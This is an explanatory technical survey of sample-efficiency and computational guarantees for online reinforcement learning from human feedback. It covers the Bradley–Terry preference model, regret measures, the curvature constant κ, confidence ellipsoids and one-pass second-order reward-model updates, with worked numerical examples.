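# Sample efficiency guarantees for online reinforcement learning from human feedback with one-pass reward updates

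## Learning from comparisons online: the setting and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though few can write down a formula for a good one. Developers collect these comparisons, fit a numerical score called the reward to them, and then adjust the model so that its answers earn a higher reward. In offline RLHF, they collect all the comparisons before training. In online RLHF, the model answers new prompts, people compare the answers, and developers use each batch of comparisons to improve the model before it writes the next batch of answers.

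Experiments support the online version. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model both online and offline. Their best online method, which also sought out responses whose reward was uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. A larger model simulated the human raters, so the experiment did not measure this tenfold saving with real people. Savings of that size would matter because human feedback is expensive. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on only about 30,000 pieces of feedback.

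Theorists want to know how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a policy of a given quality, and how much computation and memory it takes to process each one. The second question got less attention until recently. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions. Its method updates the reward model once with each comparison, then discards the comparison.

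### One round

Suppose a user types "Why is the sky blue?" and the model writes two answers. The first is that air scatters sunlight, and the second is that the sky reflects the sea. A rater picks the first, so the system records y = 1; it would have recorded y = 0 if the rater had picked the second. This choice is one comparison, the unit in which samples are counted. The system then shifts its reward estimate a little, so that answers resembling the first score higher and answers resembling the second score lower. Finally, it updates the policy, the rule that turns prompts into responses, to favour responses that now score well.

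Li and colleagues treat the policy update as optional in each round, since a learner can put it off until the end. With language models, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes maximising this KL-regularised objective as a standard stage of RLHF.

To prove guarantees about this loop, theorists model it as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, plays one at a time and sees only what that machine pays. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each play. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the prompt as the context x and the response as the action a. The response does not affect which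 prompt comes next, so problems with several dependent steps need a richer model.

An ordinary bandit learner takes one action and sees a noisy reward for it. In the preference-based setting, the learner picks two actions, a and a′, and sees which one won but never the reward of either. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) sets out this contrast and adds that the aim is still to accumulate as much reward as possible.

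The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference in reward, through the logistic function σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)):

P(y = 1 | x, a, a′) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) )

If the two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. The rater chooses the better response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Real raters may not behave this way. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, as Chen and colleagues point out. This does no harm when the task is to choose among responses to one prompt, because the same response is still the best.

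The second assumption is that the reward is linear:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)ᵀθ*

The feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the reward parameter θ* holds the unknown weight of each. Zhu and colleagues suggest removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model and using the output of the remaining layers as φ. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, d is 4,096. The theory keeps φ fixed, although real training often changes it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI kept training the features of InstructGPT's reward model.

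Let z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) be the feature difference, so that the rater prefers a with probability σ(zᵀθ*). Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, and θ* = (2, 1). If the scattering answer has features (0.6, 0.2) and the sea answer has (0.1, 0.5), then z = (0.5, −0.3), the reward difference is 0.7, and the rater picks the scattering answer 67% of the time. The learner knows z but sees only one choice per comparison, and must estimate θ* from many such choices. This is logistic regression, except that the learner may be able to influence which z comes next.

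The theorems also assume that feature vectors have length at most L and that θ* has length at most B, so rewards lie between −BL and BL and differ by at most 2BL. A rater therefore picks the better response at most 88% of the time when BL = 1, but up to 99.995% of the time when BL = 5. A comparison whose outcome is almost certain in advance teaches the learner very little, and the bounds account for this through a curvature constant κ. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) cap feature vectors at length 1 in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, while Ji, He and Gu (2024) cap them at L/2 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, so their constants are comparable only after conversion.

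### Who chooses what to compare

Li and colleagues distinguish three protocols, which differ in how much of each comparison the learner controls.

Under passive collection, the learner chooses neither the prompts nor the responses. Both come from outside, perhaps from a log of old conversations, and the learner only observes the raters' answers. If the log never contains a certain kind of response, the learner cannot request comparisons that include it. Zhu and colleagues study this case with the whole dataset available at once, and Li and colleagues study it with comparisons arriving one by one.

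At the opposite extreme is active collection, where the learner picks the prompt from a pool and also picks both responses. This suits a company that pays raters and can ask them any question. Das and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the prompt and pair of responses it is most uncertain about.

Deployment is an intermediate case, in which users supply the prompts and the learner chooses the two responses. The most informative response may well be a bad one, and a user who came for help has to read it.

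### Gap, regret and the number of comparisons

When raters are paid to judge, a bad response along the way hurts no one, and only the final policy matters. The natural measure is then the suboptimality gap. If π* is the best policy and ρ is the distribution that prompts come from, the gap of a learned policy π is

SubOpt(π) = E over x ~ ρ of [ r(x, π*(x)) − r(x, π(x)) ]

This is an average over prompts. Das and colleagues instead use the loss on the worst prompt, and they prove that asking about randomly drawn prompts can fail by that measure. In one instance of their construction, there are 10,000 prompts with two possible responses each, and the learner can request 100 comparisons. The feature difference is the same vector on 9,999 prompts and points in another direction on the remaining one. Random draws will very probably miss that odd prompt, and the reward fitted to the others ranks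 its two responses in the wrong order. With probability at least 98%, the learner ends up choosing the worse response there, at a loss of about 9.2. But if users bring all 10,000 prompts equally often, the average loss is only about 0.0009. A bound on the worst prompt also bounds the average, so it is the stronger guarantee, and it is preferable if a rare prompt could do outsized harm.

Sample complexity turns the gap around: fix a target ε, and ask how many comparisons are sufficient to bring the gap down to ε. Many of the bounds in this field have the form C/√T, where T is the number of comparisons and C collects everything else, such as the dimension d. Setting C/√T = ε and solving gives

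T = C²/ε²

If C = 10, the sufficient number of comparisons is 2,500 for a gap of 0.2, 10,000 for a gap of 0.1, and 40,000 for a gap of 0.05. Halving the gap quadruples the number. The number also grows with the square of C, so a proof that reduces C by a factor of three reduces the sufficient number of comparisons by a factor of nine.

In deployment the responses along the way count, because users see them. Regret adds up what they lose. Li and colleagues define it as

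Reg(T) = Σₜ [ r(xₜ, π*(xₜ)) − ½( r(xₜ, aₜ) + r(xₜ, a′ₜ) ) ]

If the best response is worth 2.0 and the user sees responses worth 1.8 and 1.0, the losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the round's regret is their average, 0.6. (Sekhari and colleagues add the two losses instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.) If total regret over T rounds is C√T, the average loss per round shrinks as C/√T. With C = 10 again, total regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 2,000 after 40,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round.

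These are the same numbers as for the gap, and Chen and colleagues explain why. Suppose prompts always come from the same distribution, and we run the algorithm for T rounds and keep one of the T policies it used, picked at random. The expected gap of that policy is the average regret per round, so a regret bound of C√T gives an expected gap of at most C/√T. To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, they multiply this one by 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, that makes the gap bound 20 times larger and the sufficient number of comparisons 400 times larger.

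### Charging for one response or for both

Ji and colleagues also bound regret, but they count only the regret of the first response, aₜ. They argue that a user who sees several candidates will take the best one, so only the response taken should count. This is reasonable for many products, but their formula does not quite match it, because it counts the first response even when the user prefers the second.

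If regret counts only the first response, the learner can put its best guess there and use the second response to experiment without adding to its regret. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues does this, drawing the second response uniformly at random. Suppose the first response is always perfect and a random one falls short by 1 on average. After 10,000 rounds, the one-response regret is zero, but the regret as measured by Li and colleagues is 5,000 and keeps growing in proportion to T.

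The reverse cannot happen. Each response's loss is at least zero, so the loss on the first response is at most twice the average loss on the pair. A bound on the two-response regret therefore gives a bound on the one-response regret that is twice as large. The converse does not hold, so the two-response measure is stricter.

An older and simpler setting shows how large the difference can be. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, consider a fixed set of N items with no prompts. A round incurs no weak regret if either slot holds the best item, but both slots must hold it to avoid strong regret. Where losses are graded, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) defines weak regret by the better of the pair and strong regret by their mean, which is the form that Li and colleagues use. Chen and Frazier give an algorithm whose expected weak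 regret stays below a constant however long it runs. They cite an earlier result showing that strong regret must grow at least in proportion to N log T in the worst case.

A fourth quantity, query complexity, counts only the rounds in which the learner asks for a preference, since a deployed system need not ask every time it answers. Ji and colleagues' learner asks when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, and Sekhari and colleagues' learner asks when more than one response could still be the best. A system might thus serve a million prompts and collect 20,000 comparisons. Ji and colleagues bound the number of queries by a term of order d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best response and any suboptimal one. This bound can be large for language models, because a prompt can have many responses that are almost as good as the best one, and Δ = 0.01 already makes 1/Δ²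 equal to 10,000. Li and colleagues' learners receive a preference in every round, so for them T counts both rounds and comparisons.

### Reading a bound

Nearly all of these results hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the randomness comes from which prompts are drawn and how the raters choose. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 out of 100 independent runs should on average end within the bound. This guarantee doesn't apply if the assumptions are false. When a proof handles δ directly, higher confidence requires few extra comparisons. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted reward by a multiple of √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of comparisons. At d = 4,096, tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 6.9, so the same bound requires about 0.1% more comparisons.

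Ordinary O notation drops constant factors, and Õ also drops logarithmic factors, which can be large. For example, one ingredient of the bounds in Li and colleagues contains the factor (log(t/δ))², which is about 177 after 30,000 comparisons with δ = 0.05. The number of comparisons needed scales with the inverse square of the gap, so taking this factor literally would multiply that number by more than 30,000. Proofs of this kind are loose, and nobody should expect that penalty in practice, but Õ bounds are still useful only for comparing growth rates, not for setting a labelling budget. Some papers define Õ differently. Ji and colleagues do not let it absorb logarithms of T, a restriction they need because they claim a regret that stays constant as T grows.

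### The cost of refitting

So far we have measured statistical efficiency by counting comparisons. Computational efficiency depends on the time and memory the learner uses to process them. A method can need few comparisons but a lot of time or memory, or the reverse.

The standard way to estimate θ* is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ under which the recorded answers were most probable. No formula gives that θ directly, so it is computed in steps, each of which uses the whole dataset. Li and colleagues calculate that after t comparisons, each step takes t gradient evaluations and the learner needs about log t steps to make the numerical error negligible, so one refit takes on the order of t log t evaluations. The learner must also keep all t comparisons in memory. Ignoring constants, refitting after every comparison up to T = 30,000, the number in their passive experiments,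 would take over four billion evaluations, while a method that handles each comparison once would take about 30,000.

Not every setting imposes this burden on the learner. Under passive collection, the learner can fit the reward once, at the end, which averages about log T evaluations per comparison, although it must still store the data. Active collection and deployment need an up-to-date estimate throughout, because the choice of the next pair depends on it. Refitting less often is a compromise. Asghari and colleagues retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 400 batches of 64 choices. They note that shorter intervals improve performance but make the computation onerous.

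Their online method avoids the problem by adjusting the reward model a little after each batch instead of refitting it from scratch. Incremental updates that take little computation therefore already work in experiments, but without further argument they have no guarantee. A learner that has discarded its data cannot reconsider old answers in light of new ones, as a refit can. It has to keep a fixed-size summary with enough information from the old comparisons for its estimate to stay about as accurate as a refit's.

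## How much a comparison reveals about the reward

To judge whether a summary keeps enough of the old comparisons, we need a measure of how much information each one carried. Logistic regression supplies it through the loss, which is small when the estimated reward made the rater's answer likely and large when it made the answer unlikely. For one comparison with feature difference z and answer y, a candidate parameter θ has the loss

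ℓ(θ) = −y log σ(zᵀθ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(zᵀθ))

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that θ gives to the rater's choice. In the blue-sky example, θ* gives the scattering answer a 67% chance of winning. The loss at θ* is 0.40 if the rater picks that answer and 1.10 if the rater picks the sea answer.

The slope of the logistic function is σ′ = σ(1 − σ), which makes the derivatives short. With respect to w = zᵀθ, the loss has derivative σ(w) − 1 when y = 1 and σ(w) when y = 0. Both equal σ(w) − y, and the chain rule adds a factor z:

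∇ℓ(θ) = (σ(zᵀθ) − y) z

The gradient is the prediction error times the feature difference. A learner that starts from θ = 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being picked. If the rater picks the scattering answer, the gradient is −0.5z = (−0.25, 0.15), and a step against it raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on brevity. The true weight on brevity is positive, so the step moves the accuracy weight in the right direction but the brevity weight in the wrong one. The learner needs many comparisons with different z to separate the effects of the two weights.

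Differentiating again removes y altogether:

∇²ℓ(θ) = σ′(zᵀθ) zzᵀ

This matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves around θ. Where it curves sharply, a small change in θ makes the answer fit noticeably worse, so the answer narrows down θ. Statisticians therefore use the Hessian to measure the information in one answer. The factor zzᵀ confines this information to the direction z, so two responses with identical features, for which z = 0, give no information. The factor σ′ sets the amount of information. It is also the variance of the rater's answer, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Using this equality between curvature and variance improves the bounds by a factor of √κ.

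### Why a nearly certain answer teaches little

The reciprocal of the slope is 1/σ′(w) = 2 + e^w + e^(−w). The last column of the table uses the standard large-sample approximation, in which the estimate of a pair's reward difference from n comparisons has a standard error of √(1/(nσ′)).

| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | 1/σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
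|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 602 |

Raters pick the worse response about once in 150 comparisons when the reward difference is 5, and about once in 400 when it is 6. A hundred comparisons will probably contain no such mistakes in either case, so they are hardly enough to distinguish 5 from 6. But they are easily enough to distinguish a difference of 0 from a difference of 1, since the expected number of wins rises from 50 to 73.

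In a lopsided comparison, a single answer often reveals which response is better, but not by how much. If the rater preferred the worse response, the estimate would change a lot, because the prediction error would be close to 1, but this happens too rarely to make up for all the answers that change almost nothing. Das and colleagues raise this point against an earlier algorithm that drew the second response at random. They argue that a rater would nearly always prefer the first response, so the learner would learn very little from the comparison.

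### The curvature constant κ

The theorems need a single number that covers the least informative comparison possible. This is the curvature constant

κ = max 1/σ′(zᵀθ)

where the maximum runs over all prompts, all pairs of responses and all θ of length at most B. The limits B and L keep zᵀθ between −2BL and 2BL. Since 2 + e^w + e^(−w) grows as w moves away from zero in either direction, its largest value is at the ends of that range:

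κ ≤ 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL)

The bound is 9.5 for BL = 1, 150 for BL = 2.5 and about 22,000 for BL = 5. (Zhu and colleagues write LB instead of 2LB in the exponent of their pairwise bound, although their assumptions allow differences of up to 2LB, the exponent they use later for ranked lists.)

Because the maximum includes every permitted θ, κ depends on the analyst's choice of B as well as on the raters. If L = 1 and θ* has length 1, choosing B = 2.5 to be safe, instead of B = 1, raises the bound on κ from 9.5 to 150 without any change in how people answer. Some papers, such as *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, avoid this by evaluating the slope only at θ*. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) keep both versions in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* and observe that the one at θ* is never larger. Much of the theory of κ comes from logistic bandits,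 in which the learner picks one action and sees a yes or no, such as a click, whose probability is the logistic function of a linear score. The mathematics is close to that of comparisons.

Li and colleagues computed κ while training their reward model and report 171.62 ± 85.49. Solving p(1 − p) = 1/171.62 gives p ≈ 0.994, which means the better response in a pair wins about 994 times out of 1,000. The ends of the reported range correspond to p ≈ 0.988 and 0.996. A maximum over all permitted parameters would be one fixed number, but the reported value varied during training, so it presumably describes the most lopsided pairs under the parameter estimates at each point in training. If so, it measures how close to certain the fitted model's predictions were, and real raters may disagree more often than the model predicts.

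At κ = 172, √κ is about 13, so a gap bound with a factor of κ is about 13 times larger than the same bound with √κ. The sufficient number of comparisons grows with the square of the bound, so it is 172 times larger.

### Maximum likelihood and confidence ellipsoids

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ minimises the sum of the losses of all comparisons so far. None of their Hessians is negative in any direction, so the sum is convex and has no false minima. Where the gradients add up to zero,

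Σ σ(zᵢᵀθ̂) zᵢ = Σ yᵢzᵢ

At the minimum of the loss, the predicted outcomes, weighted by feature differences, match the observed ones. This minimum may not exist, because if some θ ranks every pair as the raters did, making θ longer always reduces the loss. Analysts therefore restrict θ to length at most B or add a penalty proportional to λ‖θ‖².

A learner also needs to know how wrong θ̂ might be, and this depends on the direction. Two matrices keep track of it:

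V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ

H(θ) = λI + Σ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

The covariance matrix V gives every comparison full weight, however predictable the answer. The local Hessian matrix H weights each comparison by the information in its answer. Either one defines a norm, ‖u‖_M = √(uᵀMu), and a confidence set of the form

{ θ : ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ β }

This is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, narrow in the directions where M is large. If it contains θ*, the error in the estimated reward difference of any pair is at most β‖z‖_{M⁻¹}. A learner can therefore compute its uncertainty about each pair before asking for a comparison.

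Suppose two features have true weights 0 and 5, and the data contain 400 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and 400 of responses that differ by one unit in the second. Ignoring λ, V is 400 in both directions. H is 400/4 = 100 in the first direction and 400/150 ≈ 2.7 in the second, because the answers to the second set of comparisons were almost certain in advance. An H-ellipsoid of radius β extends 0.10β in the first direction and 0.61β in the second, which correctly reflects how much better the first weight is known.

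The two matrices obey a simple inequality. Every weight σ′ in H is at least 1/κ, so for any vector u

uᵀHu ≥ λ‖u‖² + (1/κ) Σ (zᵢᵀu)² ≥ (1/κ) uᵀVu

The second step holds because κ is at least 4, which makes λ larger than λ/κ. In matrix notation, the result is H ⪰ V/κ. Therefore ‖u‖_V ≤ √κ ‖u‖_H, so multiplying an error bound in the H norm by √κ gives a bound in the V norm.

### From κ√d to √(κd)

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate in the V norm. Their result uses an average instead of a sum and γ in place of 1/κ. Converted to the notation used here, and with a small enough λ, the bound is of order κ√(d + log(1/δ)), or κ√d for short.

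The usual argument for such a bound first limits the gradient of the total loss at θ*, then uses the loss's curvature to limit the distance from θ* to θ̂. The gradient at θ*, called g, is not zero because raters choose at random, but each prediction error has variance at most 1/4, which keeps g at order √d in the V⁻¹ norm. The total loss has curvature at least V/κ, so the gradient goes from g at θ* to zero at θ̂ within a distance of κ times the size of g, which is of order κ√d. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) uses the same argument with explicit constants and makes it hold at every round simultaneously, so the full factor κ remains in current work.

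Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, identified why the argument above is loose. The first step assumes the largest possible slope, 1/4, and the second assumes the smallest, 1/κ, but no comparison can have both. Where the loss is flat, the answers are also nearly free of noise.

For example, if a single pair whose rewards differ by 5 is compared 10,000 times, the two-step argument bounds the standard deviation of g by 50 and divides by a curvature of 10,000/150 ≈ 66, which gives an error of 0.75. The actual standard deviation of g at this reward difference is only about 8, so the typical error is 0.12. The two-step argument therefore overstates the error by a factor of √κ/2, or about six.

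A local analysis uses the true slope in both steps. When the comparisons are fixed in advance, H(θ*) equals the covariance of g apart from the λ term. The size of g in the H⁻¹ norm is therefore of order √d, with no κ. The curvature near θ* is also H, so the error of θ̂ is of order √d in the H norm. Converting to the V norm multiplies this by √κ, giving √(κd). In the example with two features, this conversion replaces the H-ellipsoid with a circle of radius 0.61β, which overstates the uncertainty in the well-estimated first weight by a factor of six.

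There were two obstacles to a proof. First, the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so the terms of g are not independent, and the standard inequality for such sums used the worst-case variance. Faury and colleagues proved a version that uses the actual variances. With λ = d log T, it bounds g in the norm of H⁻¹ by a multiple of √(d log T). Second, H depends on the unknown θ*, but the slope of the logistic function changes at a rate no larger than the slope itself. This property, called self-concordance, limits how much H can differ between two nearby parameters.

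Faury and colleagues used these tools to reduce the factor κ to √κ in the regret of an algorithm that still refits by maximum likelihood. This confirmed a conjecture Filippi and colleagues made in 2010. Abeille and colleagues later built their algorithm on the same kind of confidence set, with a radius of order √(d log t) and no factor of κ.

A radius without κ can be larger than the one it replaces when rewards are moderate, although it becomes the smaller of the two as rewards grow. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, construct ellipsoids in the H norm around a penalised likelihood estimate. These are valid at every round and for adaptively chosen data, but their radius grows roughly with the fourth power of the bound on θ*. When that bound is 5 and feature vectors have length at most 1, κ is about 150 in their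 setting and √κ about 12, while the factor in their radius exceeds 2,600. They acknowledge that an earlier result by Lee, Yun and Jun depends less heavily on the bound on θ*, though it requires finite dimension and strictly binary answers.

### Is the one-pass estimate statistically better?

Li and colleagues prove that their one-pass estimate has an error of order √d in the H norm, and hence √(κd) in the V norm, up to logarithmic factors. They compare this with κ√d for maximum likelihood, citing Das and colleagues among others, and conclude that their result improves on earlier bounds by a factor of at least √κ.

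The comparison is correct for the bound of Zhu and colleagues but not for that of Das and colleagues, who had already proved that maximum likelihood has an error of order √d in the H norm when B is held fixed. They start from the set of parameters whose total loss is close to the minimum. This set is roughly an H-ellipsoid, and they use self-concordance to turn it into an exact one. Their policy bound under active collection is of order d√(κ/T). Li and colleagues obtain the same rate and say so when they present their theorem.

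| Estimate | Analysis | Error in the V norm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Worst-case slope | κ√d | Zhu and colleagues |
| Maximum likelihood | Local slope | √(κd) | Das and colleagues |
| One-pass | Local slope | √(κd) | Li and colleagues |

The entire √κ improvement comes from the analysis, since the factor disappears between the first two rows, where only the analysis changes. Changing only the estimator, as in the last two rows, leaves the rate the same. Das and colleagues make nearly the same comparison within one paper. They also analyse a general method that does not use self-concordance, find that its bound is larger by √κ, and attribute the difference to self-concordance. Their comparison does not fully isolate that property, because the general method also fits squared errors instead of the likelihood.

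Classical statistics gives another reason to doubt that a one-pass estimate could be more accurate than maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues show that, with enough data from a fixed source, the errors of maximum likelihood follow a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the information matrix. The average squared error in the H norm is then d, whatever κ is. By standard theory, no regular estimator has a smaller covariance in this limit, so a one-pass method can match maximum likelihood but not improve on it.

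The one-pass estimate has no advantage in the logarithmic factors either. Li and colleagues state a radius proportional to (log(t/δ))², while the radius of Das and colleagues contains only the square root of a logarithm. Part of this difference comes from a loosely stated bound, because the terms in the one-pass proof grow more slowly than (log(t/δ))².

For passive collection and deployment, Li and colleagues improve the published rates they compare against. But their proofs use the estimator only through its confidence set, so a likelihood estimate with an H-norm radius of order √d would give the same rates in T, d and κ. Their contribution is to reach this accuracy with little computation. Efficient algorithms were not guaranteed to be this accurate. Abeille and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make such algorithms fully online and efficient had regret bounds proportional to κ.

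### What refitting costs

The drawback of maximum likelihood is the computation it requires. A refit at round t takes O(t log t) gradient evaluations, so all T rounds together take O(T² log T). Doubling the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 60,000 multiplies the total by 4.3. The constant hidden by this notation can also be large, because plain gradient descent needs more steps when the loss is nearly flat in some directions, as it is when κ is large.

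Storage grows as O(t). With 4,096 features in single precision, 30,000 feature differences take up about 490 megabytes, which is a lot for a phone but not for a data centre.

Whether the time matters depends on what each evaluation involves. Das and colleagues point out that a learner can compute the feature differences once and store them, instead of running the language model on the same text again. Each evaluation then takes some 16,000 additions and multiplications. Ignoring the hidden constant, all the refits up to T = 30,000 would need about 76 trillion of these operations, which a data-centre GPU could do in minutes. If training also changes the features, the stored values go out of date, and each of more than four billion evaluations requires a pass through the language model, which no developer could afford.

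Counting gradients also leaves out the work of computing the matrix H. Its weights depend on the current estimate, so after each refit the learner must recompute all t weights and sum t matrices of size d × d. At d = 4,096 and t = 30,000, this takes roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic as the refit itself. Das and colleagues therefore use V in the practical version of their algorithm, which grows by one term per comparison and whose old terms never change. The one-pass update of Li and colleagues keeps a form of H but fixes the weight of each comparison when it arrives, so this matrix also grows by one term at a time.

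## Updating the reward model once per comparison

Near its minimum, a sum of many logistic losses is shaped roughly like a bowl, which can be described by where its bottom lies and how steeply its sides rise in each direction. A one-pass learner therefore carries from round to round an estimate θₜ and a matrix Hₜ that records the curvature of all the losses so far. It updates both with each comparison, then deletes the comparison.

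One-pass updates are older than their use with human feedback. *Scalable Generalized Linear Bandits* (2017) showed how to build a confidence set from the predictions of any online learner, and applied this to the online Newton step, whose computation per round does not grow. But that step uses the worst-case curvature 1/κ for every observation, and the regret bound is proportional to κ. In *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022), Faury, Abeille and colleagues explain that a sharper analysis cannot fix this because the worst-case constant is part of the update rule, even when the estimate is close to θ*. Their update instead uses an estimated slope for each observation.

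### An exact newest loss and a quadratic past

When comparison t arrives, with feature difference zₜ and answer yₜ, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over ‖θ‖ ≤ B of { ℓₜ(θ) + (1/2η) ‖θ − θₜ‖²_{Hₜ} }

Hₜ = λI + Σ_{i<t} σ′(zᵢᵀθᵢ₊₁) zᵢzᵢᵀ

The first term is the exact loss of the newest comparison. The second, which replaces all the earlier losses, penalizes moving away from θₜ heavily in directions that earlier comparisons covered well and lightly elsewhere. This update is a form of online mirror descent because it balances fit to the newest loss against distance from the current estimate. A larger step size η gives the newest comparison more influence.

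If the limit on the length of θ does not come into play, setting the derivative to zero gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (σ(zₜᵀθₜ₊₁) − yₜ) Hₜ⁻¹zₜ

This version is called implicit mirror descent because the new estimate appears on both sides of the equation. The prediction error on the right is measured after the update, so the step is smaller when the new estimate predicts the answer better.

Faury and colleagues treat the newest loss differently from the old ones because of its shape. The sum of many losses is strongly curved, so a quadratic fits it well. No quadratic can match the tails of a single logistic loss, which flattens out where the parameter strongly predicts the observed answer and approaches a straight line where it strongly predicts the opposite answer.

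The equation has no closed-form solution, so the learner solves it numerically. Faury and colleagues bound the computation at order d²(log t)² per round, which later papers quote as log t. In practice the logarithm matters little. Unless the length limit binds, the new estimate lies on the line through θₜ in the direction Hₜ⁻¹zₜ, so after computing that direction, the learner only has to find how far to move along it.

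The warm-up was a more serious drawback. The proof required the logistic slope to be similar at any two parameters the learner might still consider. To ensure this, the first version of the algorithm began with a phase of forced exploration whose length is proportional to κ and, in the theorem, also to d². Faury and colleagues' second version instead tests the slopes during learning. It sets aside observations that fail the test and uses them to narrow the range of permitted parameters. They prove that the number of failures is at most of order κ, and in their simulations no observation failed.

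### From a first-order step to a second-order one

Replacing the newest loss with its tangent at the old estimate θₜ gives the closed-form update θₜ − ηHₜ⁻¹gₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of that loss at θₜ. This is ordinary first-order mirror descent. It tends to overshoot because the tangent keeps falling at the same rate however far the estimate moves, while the true loss levels off. Li and colleagues point out that using the gradient at the old estimate instead of the new one leads to a notably worse convergence rate.

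In 2023 Zhang and Sugiyama, in *Online (Multinomial) Logistic Bandit*, kept one more term of the expansion:

ℓ̃ₜ(θ) = ℓₜ(θₜ) + gₜᵀ(θ − θₜ) + ½ σ′(zₜᵀθₜ) (zₜᵀ(θ − θₜ))²

The slope of this approximation changes as θ moves, and at the new estimate it differs from the true slope only by an amount of the order of the squared step. Because the added term is quadratic, it merges with the quadratic for the past, and the minimum again has a closed form. Zhang and Sugiyama also proved their bound without a warm-up or a slope test. Li and colleagues apply this update to comparisons, with the feature difference in place of the features of a single action. Starting from θ₁ = 0 and H₁ = λI, their learner does the following with each comparison:

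1. Compute the gradient gₜ = (σ(zₜᵀθₜ) − yₜ)zₜ.
2. Form a temporary matrix H̃ₜ = Hₜ + ησ′(zₜᵀθₜ)zₜzₜᵀ.
3. Take the step θ′ = θₜ − ηH̃ₜ⁻¹gₜ.
4. If θ′ is longer than B, replace it by the permitted point closest to it in the H̃ₜ norm. The result is θₜ₊₁.
5. Set Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + σ′(zₜᵀθₜ₊₁)zₜzₜᵀ, and discard the comparison.

The learner computes the slope σ′ twice, first at the old estimate for the temporary matrix and then at the new estimate, θₜ₊₁, for the permanent matrix. The second value is necessary for the proof, which measures the distance from θₜ₊₁ to the true parameter. The learner never recomputes this value, even if later estimates strongly favor one response in the pair.

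Step 4 moves to the closest allowed point in the H̃ norm, which can differ from the result of shortening the vector. Suppose B = 1, H̃ is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and the step lands on (0.8, 0.8). Shortening this vector to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). Step 4 gives about (0.80, 0.60), which barely changes the well-measured first weight and shrinks mainly the second.

### One win and one loss

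Take a single feature with B = L = 1. The step size that Li and colleagues prescribe is

η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 ≈ 2.35

Suppose λ = 1 and the learner sees the same pair twice, with z = 1 each time. The first response wins the first comparison and loses the second.

At θ = 0 the learner predicts a 50% chance of a win, so the win gives a gradient of −0.5. The slope is 0.25, and the temporary matrix is 1 + 2.35 × 0.25 ≈ 1.59. The estimate moves to 2.35 × 0.5/1.59 ≈ 0.74. The slope at this new estimate is 0.219, so the permanent matrix becomes 1.219. The learner now predicts a 68% chance of a win, so the loss gives a gradient of 0.68. The temporary matrix is 1.219 + 2.35 × 0.219 ≈ 1.73, and the estimate falls by 2.35 × 0.68/1.73 ≈ 0.92, to −0.18.

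| Method | After the win | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First-order mirror descent | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| Implicit mirror descent | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Second-order (one-pass) update | 0.74 | −0.18 |
| Refit with penalty θ²/2 | 0.40 | 0 |

Without the limit at B = 1, the first-order step would have gone to 1.17. The second-order update stays close to the implicit one. All three mirror descent methods end below zero, although one win and one loss are balanced evidence. If the loss came first, each would end as far above zero as it now ends below. A refit gives zero in either order.

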